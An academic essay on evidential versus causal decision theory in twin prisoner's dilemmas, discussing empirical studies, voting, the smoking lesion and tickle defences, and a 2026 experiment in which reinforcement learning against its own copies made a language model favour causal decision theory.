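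The same reasoning applies to a player who thinks it equally likely that one third or two thirds of people cooperate, and who sees herself as a typical member of the group. For her, *a* is 5/9 and *b* is 4/9. The difference of 1/9 is more than a hundred times what Lewis's game requires, but a 5/9 chance of a match is too low in the other two games. If she instead thinks every rate of cooperation from 0 to 1 is equally likely, *a* is 2/3 and *b* is 1/3. This puts her exactly at the threshold in Schwarz's game and still below the threshold in the $10 game.

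She also learns less from her own choice the more she knows about other people. If she begins with no idea of the rate and then sees how 1,000 randomly chosen players moved, *a* − *b* falls to 1/1,003, just too low even for Lewis's game. She would then have good evidential grounds for cooperating only if she thought this opponent was more like her than a random stranger is.

Dawes also reports evidence that people predict others better when they rely on their own responses. He and Mulford asked Oregon students how most Berkeley students had answered items on a personality questionnaire. The Oregon students were quite accurate when they predicted that the majority agreed with them, but had no accuracy when they predicted that it disagreed.

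Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tried to separate reasonable inference from real bias. They asked 122 Brown University undergraduates whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and later what percentage of people in general would agree. The students' own answers had a correlation of 0.18 with the actual rates of agreement, so they carried some information. The students' estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the actual rates, which fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers. What little accuracy the estimates had therefore came from the students projecting their own views onto others.

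But the students projected too much. On average, they overestimated how many people agreed with statements they themselves endorsed, relative to those they rejected, even after the researchers explained the bias or showed them the correct percentages as they went along. In a second experiment, 97 students estimated agreement with one statement after learning how another student, supposedly chosen at random, had answered it. Their own answer and the other student's should have counted equally, but estimates differed by about 21 percentage points depending on their own answer and by less than 10 depending on the other student's.

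These results partly support Ahmed. People learn something about others from their own responses, but they tend to overestimate how much. A player who feels sure that others will choose as she does should therefore lower her estimate of *a* − *b*. In Lewis's game this will rarely change what she should do, but in the $10 game it easily could. Answers to a personality test are also only indirect evidence of how people choose in a dilemma. Players of the prisoner's dilemma do tend to expect others to choose as they do, a pattern Rubinstein and Salant discuss in *Isn't everyone like me?* But some may cooperate because they already expect cooperation, in which case their choice isn't the source of their belief.

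### Cooperating only while the other move is unknown

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tested how people play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with and without knowing the other player's move. Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other had defected and 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, but 37% when they didn't know the other's move.

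Many people defected in both of the first two situations and cooperated in the third. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. It says that if you would choose an act whether or not something is true, you should choose it without knowing which is the case. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people often fail to think through each possibility when they are uncertain, and they interpreted Newcomb's problem in the same way.

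On Ahmed's view of dominance, these players need not have made a mistake. If a player knows that the other has cooperated, *a* and *b* are both 1, and if she knows that the other has defected, they are both 0. In either case her own choice gives her no new evidence about the other's move, so EDT recommends defecting, as CDT does. But while she doesn't know the other's move, *a* can be greater than *b*, and if the gap is large enough, EDT recommends cooperating. A consistent follower of EDT could therefore produce the pattern that Shafir and Tversky regard as a failure of reasoning.

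The results don't show that the players reasoned this way. Simple kindness is a poor explanation, since a kind player should be at least as willing to cooperate when she knows the other player has cooperated as when she doesn't know. But some players may have stopped thinking before they compared the possible moves, as Shafir and Tversky suggest, and their choices would look the same. The experiment also can't settle whether the sure-thing principle applies here, because that is the dispute about dominance that divides the two theories.

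### Voting with many similar people

An election extends the argument from one similar player to millions. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* develops the evidential case for voting that Ahmed makes briefly in section 4.6 of his book. In one example, Daisy is a much better candidate than Donald, and voting for her means missing a couple of hours of work. On CDT, a vote is worth casting only for the chance that it changes the result. An optimistic estimate of that chance is one in ten million in an American swing state, and it is far smaller in a safe state where forecasters give Daisy well over a 99% chance of winning.

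On EDT, the voter should compare Daisy's chance of winning given that she votes with Daisy's chance given that she stays at home. Many other people have similar backgrounds and respond to similar considerations, so her decision to vote is evidence that more of them will vote too. Because some of them live in swing states, her vote can be good news about the national result even if Daisy is certain to win the voter's own state.

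The paper argues that a person's vote can be evidence of how others will vote even when she already has polls, past results and expert forecasts, because the result in swing states often remains uncertain and extra information can also strengthen the correlation between her vote and theirs. For example, polls might show that other voters care about the same things as she does.

The reply gives no numbers, but Dawes's method gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose there are ten million people like the voter, and she has no idea how many of them will vote for Daisy until she sees an accurate poll of 10,000 of them chosen at random. Her own decision then changes her estimate of the proportion by only about 0.01 percentage points, but among ten million people that is about 1,000 votes, compared with the one vote she causes directly. So the poll greatly reduces how much she learns about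 the others from her decision, but the amount isn't negligible. Whether 1,000 expected votes justify the trip depends on how close the election is. The calculation also assumes that she is a typical member of the group and learns something from her decision that she didn't already know about herself.

Her vote might also be evidence that Donald's supporters will turn out. If what brings her to the polls also brings out an equal number of them, the good news cancels out. The paper allows for this possibility but calls an exact balance unlikely. Even a partial balance would weaken the argument, though, by offsetting some of the 1,000 votes.

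The argument also applies to an undecided voter who finds that she has always voted for the loser. Her vote for Donald may then be evidence that Daisy will win, so if Daisy is the better candidate, EDT could recommend voting for Donald. The paper calls this implication odd but unsurprising, and points out that it can't apply to most people, because most people can't choose the opposite of what most others choose. A causal theorist will still find it absurd to help the worse candidate for the sake of good news. This seems a more serious problem than the polls, because better information about the correlation would only strengthen the advice to vote for Donald.

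### A language model trained against its copy

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment that trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on games against another copy of itself. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector gained 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A defecting response always scored about 1.13 points more than a cooperating one in the same group, so training favoured defection even though a group of cooperators would have scored higher than a group of defectors. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about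 decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory (EDT) to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The scoring method itself rewarded the act that does better against fixed moves, so these results are not evidence that CDT is correct. The researchers also chose a very simple setting in which the effect would be easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training.

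## Whether the correlation survives self-knowledge

A player's choice is evidence about her twin only if she learns something from it. Suppose they share a generous nature, and she has known for years that she is generous. She may then learn nothing new about either of them from leaving the thousand. If so, *a* equals *b*, and EDT recommends defecting, as CDT does.

Evidential theorists can hardly deny that self-knowledge sometimes has this effect, because they rely on it to answer the best-known objection to EDT.

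### The smoking lesion

That objection uses the case of a woman who believes that smoking is harmless but indicates a hidden cause of cancer. Ahmed calls her Susan and makes the hidden cause a lesion. She would rather smoke, whether or not she is going to get cancer, but EDT seems to tell her to abstain.

Ahmed's reply, the tickle defence, was that Susan already knows her own desires, so smoking tells her nothing new. (The name comes from an imaginary tickle in the little finger that would reveal the hidden cause directly.) His argument in section 4.3 of his book has two premises:

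1. The hidden cause leads to the act only through the agent's present desires and beliefs.
2. The agent knows these desires and beliefs well enough that her act tells her nothing more about them.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the steps in terms of probability. Let T be a full description of Susan's desires and beliefs. By the first premise, once T is given, the lesion makes no difference to how likely she is to smoke:

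Cr(smoke | T and lesion) = Cr(smoke | T and no lesion).

If Susan is certain of T, it drops out of both sides, so smoking is independent of the lesion. Independence is symmetric, so her credence that she has the lesion is the same whether or not she smokes. Her knowledge of T thus screens off smoking from the lesion, and under EDT she should smoke.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which the gene affects whether people who intend to smoke do so. Ahmed answers that people in this case can only choose whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no sign of the gene. Schwarz agrees in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*.

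Twins often resemble each other in just the way Ahmed's premises describe, which is a problem for anyone who wants to cooperate on evidential grounds. Shared genes and a shared upbringing give them similar desires, and they know what those desires are. If the defence removes every correlation that comes from a common cause, it also removes the reason to cooperate. Ahmed needs the defence to work for Susan and still leave some correlation between the twins.

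### Kind twins and hard twins

Suppose twins playing Lewis's game share a temper, which is equally likely to be kind or hard. Kind people cooperate 90% of the time and hard people 10% of the time, and given their temper, the twins choose independently. A player who hasn't thought about her temper will take her own cooperation as a sign that both are kind. So *a* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and *b* is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The table shows how EDT's advice changes as she learns more about herself.

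| What the player believes | *a* | *b* | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either temper is equally likely | 0.82 | 0.18 | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| Both are certainly kind | 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Both are 99% likely to be kind | 0.899 | 0.833 | $899,000 | $834,000 |
| Both are certainly kind, and there is a 1% chance that the twin also shares her last step of reasoning | 0.901 | 0.891 | $901,000 | $892,000 |

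Once she is certain that they are both kind, her choice gives her no evidence about her twin, and EDT recommends taking the extra thousand. But certainty is hard to reach. If she is only 99% sure, defecting would be evidence that she had misjudged herself, and would raise her credence that they are both hard from 1% to about 8%. That is easily enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. With Lewis's payoffs, she would have to be about 99.99% sure that they are both kind before EDT recommended defecting.

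This helps the case for cooperating but is a problem for the tickle defence. Susan's pleasure in smoking is small compared with the harm of cancer, so a little doubt about her own desires could make abstaining the better choice under EDT. Ahmed's second premise therefore requires her to know her desires very well.

In the last row of the table, the player knows that she and her twin are both kind, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that her twin will finish deliberating exactly as she does. This chance alone makes the gap between *a* and *b* 0.01, ten times what Lewis's game requires. It is not enough in the $10 game. Before the player considers her temper, cooperating is worth $4.10 and defecting $2.62. Once she knows they are both kind, cooperating is worth about $4.51 and defecting $9.02. To go on cooperating, she would have to be more than 53% confident that her twin will finish deliberating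 as she does.

### Similarity in the reasoning itself

Ahmed relies on a similarity of this last kind, in how the players reason or carry out their decisions. In *A Typology of Newcomb-like Problems*, Johannes Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld (2018) hold that a hidden cause can affect a rational agent's act by changing her beliefs, her desires or her decision algorithm. They assume that a follower of EDT knows her own beliefs and desires well enough to screen them off, and conclude that a supposed Newcomb problem is incoherent if the common cause works only through these. This leaves an exception for cases in which the common cause works through the algorithm.

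A player can know all her desires and beliefs before she has worked out what to do about them. Similarly, two people about to multiply the same pair of long numbers can both see the numbers, but neither knows the answer until she has done the multiplication. When one of them gets her answer, it is good evidence of what the other will get.

Ahmed's second argument about the lesion shows how it differs from the twin case, though he doesn't use it for this purpose. Suppose EDT recommends that Susan abstain because smoking would be bad news, and she knows that if she abstains, it will be for that reason. She then learns from abstaining only that she tends to follow EDT, which has nothing to do with the lesion. So smoking wouldn't be bad news, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument fails for twins. If a player cooperates because EDT recommends it, she also learns that she tends to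 follow EDT, but this is evidence that her twin, who reasons as she does, will follow it too.

This seems the right distinction, but it has an awkward consequence. A lesion could affect how people reason, making them more likely to conclude that they should smoke. Knowing their desires wouldn't screen it off, so EDT would imply that they should abstain, for the same reason it implies that twins should cooperate. Ahmed could say that no real disease works like this, but a critic who finds abstaining absurd in the ordinary case will find it just as absurd here.

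### Metatickles and ratifiability

The philosopher Ellery Eells thought that deliberation would remove any remaining correlation. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) describes an agent who calculates what each act is worth on EDT and begins to lean towards one. She treats this leaning as new evidence, recalculates, and continues until her credences and inclinations settle. Eells held that the act would by then be no evidence about anything it doesn't influence. A "metatickle", a description of the agent's own beliefs and desires, screens off the correlation.

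In the game against a twin, a player who notices that she is leaning towards cooperating will conclude that her twin is probably leaning the same way. If her own choice then gives her no further evidence about what the twin will do, *a* and *b* are equal, and she should defect.

Eells's defence assumes that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and that she knows this, as Brad Armendt puts it in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988). Eells and Elliott Sober later dropped an assumption about how common causes are related to their effects, and argued in *Common causes and decision theory* (1986) that the defence needs only weak assumptions about rational deliberation. But Eells also assumed that the common cause has no significant influence on how the agent gets from her beliefs and desires to a choice. He thought whatever made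 her rational, such as her training or genes, would overwhelm any such influence. This may be reasonable when the common cause is a lesion, but twins are likely to share the very training and genes that made them rational.

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, proposed changing its rule so that an agent chooses a *ratifiable* act, one that would still look at least as good as the alternatives if she supposed she had already decided on it. In his example, two prisoners get four years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing is ratifiable because a prisoner who has decided to confess is nearly sure that his partner will too, so he expects four years if he confesses and ten if he somehow fails to. Silence is not ratifiable, because a prisoner who has decided on it is nearly sure that his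 partner will also stay silent, so he expects one year if he stays silent and none if he confesses after all.

In a variant due to van Fraassen, whatever might stop a prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop his partner too. If he decided to confess but stayed silent, he would expect his partner to stay silent too, so silence would look better than confessing. Only silence is then ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought that the prisoner should confess, and by 1983 he no longer believed that ratifiability solves every such case. Sobel doubts that the variant is plausible, since the slips would have to come from something like a stroke or a dose of truth serum that affected both prisoners or neither.

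A defender of cooperation can object to Jeffrey's test without relying on such coincidences. The test takes the player's decision as given and measures only what evidence the act would add. But the player is still choosing what to decide, and her decision is her evidence about her twin's decision. The test therefore leaves out the correlation on which the case for cooperating depends.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines an act as ratifiable if, supposing that one does it, no alternative has a higher *causal* expected value. In Lewis's game, supposing that the player cooperates, her credence that her twin cooperates is *a*. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000*a* and defecting 1,000,000*a* + 1,000, so cooperating is never ratifiable, even against a perfect twin. Anyone who accepts Ahmed's argument against CDT has no reason to accept this test either. Skyrms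 remarks that once one has separated acts from the states they don't influence, it is simplest just to maximise causal expected value.

### How far deliberation can go

Eells's process doesn't have to end in defection. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains a result that Brian Skyrms reached about Newcomb's problem, and the result also applies to Lewis's game. Suppose the player grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher value on EDT, and that the gap between *a* and *b* closes as she nears certainty about either act. If she begins undecided, the gap is wide, so she grows more confident that she will cooperate. The gap then narrows until it reaches 0.001, where the two acts have the same value and she stops. She ends up almost sure that she will cooperate but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian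 doubts". She ends up certain of defecting only if she was nearly certain of it to begin with.

Huttegger changes the second assumption. In his model, *a* and *b* move towards each other as the player deliberates, however confident she is of either act. She may lean towards cooperating at first, but she keeps learning about her own attitudes, even when the two acts have the same value. Once the gap between *a* and *b* falls below 0.001, defecting looks better and she starts to lean towards it. He concludes that a sophisticated follower of EDT will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Lewis's game has the same payoffs, so she would defect there too.

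The argument then depends on whether the gap closes, and Huttegger doesn't claim that it always will. He says it may stay open if the agent thinks a predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. He considers this an uncomfortable position for her, because she believes that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts is influencing her choice. But this description doesn't fit a player who shares a decision procedure with her twin, because nothing bypasses her reasons. She and her twin choose alike because both act on the same reasons in the same way.

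With a perfect twin, the gap between *a* and *b* can't close while the player is still deciding, if her credences are to remain coherent. Skyrms gives the argument for a similar case, with a demon who is certain to predict the agent's act. The player starts with no credence that the two moves will differ, so she will give away a bet that pays $1 if they do. If deliberation later made her think a mismatch possible, she would pay to get the bet back, and would be sure to lose money. So as long as both acts are open to her, *a* must stay at 1 and *b* at 0.

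The argument extends to the kind twins with a 1% chance of sharing the last step. If they share it, their moves will certainly match, however long they think. So the player's probability that her twin cooperates must be at least 0.01 higher if she cooperates than if she defects, provided that her choice doesn't affect her credence that they share the step and isn't evidence that a twin who doesn't share it will do the opposite. Deliberation can remove the part of the correlation that comes from temper, but in Lewis's game the rest is enough for evidential decision theory to recommend cooperating.

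Khan shows that Huttegger's method also fails to reconcile the two theories in general. In Death in Damascus, Death tells a woman that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he reliably predicts where she will be. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. The problem is unstable for a causal theorist, because the more the woman leans towards one city, the better the other looks. If Death is 99% reliable, she should flee with a probability of 0.474 on one causal account.

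Khan has the woman deliberate as Huttegger proposes, moving her two conditional credences towards each other by equal amounts. She ends up certain to stay if her initial credences that Death is in Aleppo, given that she stays and given that she flees, add up to more than 0.9, and certain to flee if they add up to less. She could reach 0.474 by other routes, but only if the two processes in the model ran at just the right relative speeds. In Newcomb's problem these details don't matter, because the acts are equally good when the *difference* between the credences is 0.001, and the difference must pass that point on its way to zero.

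Sobel had already found a case in which EDT and CDT disagree even though deliberation is stable. A man in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He also believes that he will go for some only if a subliminal signal prompts him, and that the signal flashes only when there is popcorn. Going would be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going, and further deliberation only makes him surer that he will. These cases undermine the claim that EDT, properly applied, always agrees with CDT. But they don't give twins a new reason to cooperate, and the popcorn case is another objection to EDT.

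### Does a rational person know what she wants?

Schwarz rejects Ahmed's second premise. He argues that decision theory tells a person to choose the act that is best given her actual beliefs and desires, and that she can do this consistently without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggests that she couldn't apply the theory without this knowledge, but Schwarz thinks this confuses following a rule with being able to calculate what it recommends. Lewis made a related complaint in 1981. He granted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are.

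This objection weakens EDT's answer to the smoking lesion, because a smoker who doesn't know her own desires may learn about them by smoking, but it doesn't weaken the case for cooperating. A player who is unsure of her temper is in the first or third row of the table, where EDT recommends cooperation by a wide margin. She may also be unsure how her desires lead to her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Paul Horwich with the point that an agent may know her beliefs and desires and still doubt that she maximises expected value. She could then learn something from her choice about the predictor in Newcomb's problem, or about her twin.

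Ahmed also suggests that a person who doesn't know about her desire to smoke will discover it as she deliberates. Schwarz replies that the discovery comes too late. If she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain, smoking is no longer news, but she has already made up her mind. The value of abstaining is then undefined on EDT, because it depends on her credences conditional on an act she now gives zero probability.

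This is a problem for the tickle defence, but it protects the case for cooperating against Eells and Jeffrey. Suppose that the player in the first row of the table becomes 99% sure that she will cooperate, and learns nothing else. Then *a* is still 0.82 and *b* 0.18, so EDT still recommends cooperating. If she becomes certain, EDT can no longer compare her two options, so it can't recommend defecting.

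Schwarz's revised lesion case is more troublesome. He imagines a gene that causes cancer and also, by a separate route, a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone with the gene smokes. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this, and you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. In fact you slightly prefer to smoke, and much prefer not to get cancer. Abstaining would show that you don't have the gene, so you should abstain according to EDT and smoke according to CDT. Ahmed's second argument doesn't help here, because it assumes that you know smoking would be bad news. It wouldn't be bad news for someone with the gene, and you don't know whether you have it.

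Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the smoking case is coherent. If it is, it counts against EDT even though the twins' choices remain correlated, because a player who cooperates on Ahmed's grounds relies on the same theory that implies the smoker should abstain. She could look for a narrower principle that treats her choice as evidence about someone who reasons as she does but ignores what it indicates about her genes. Leslie made a similar distinction when he restricted quasi-causation to behaviour that comes from similar natures. But Ahmed can't adopt this distinction without giving up his claim that only the evidence matters.
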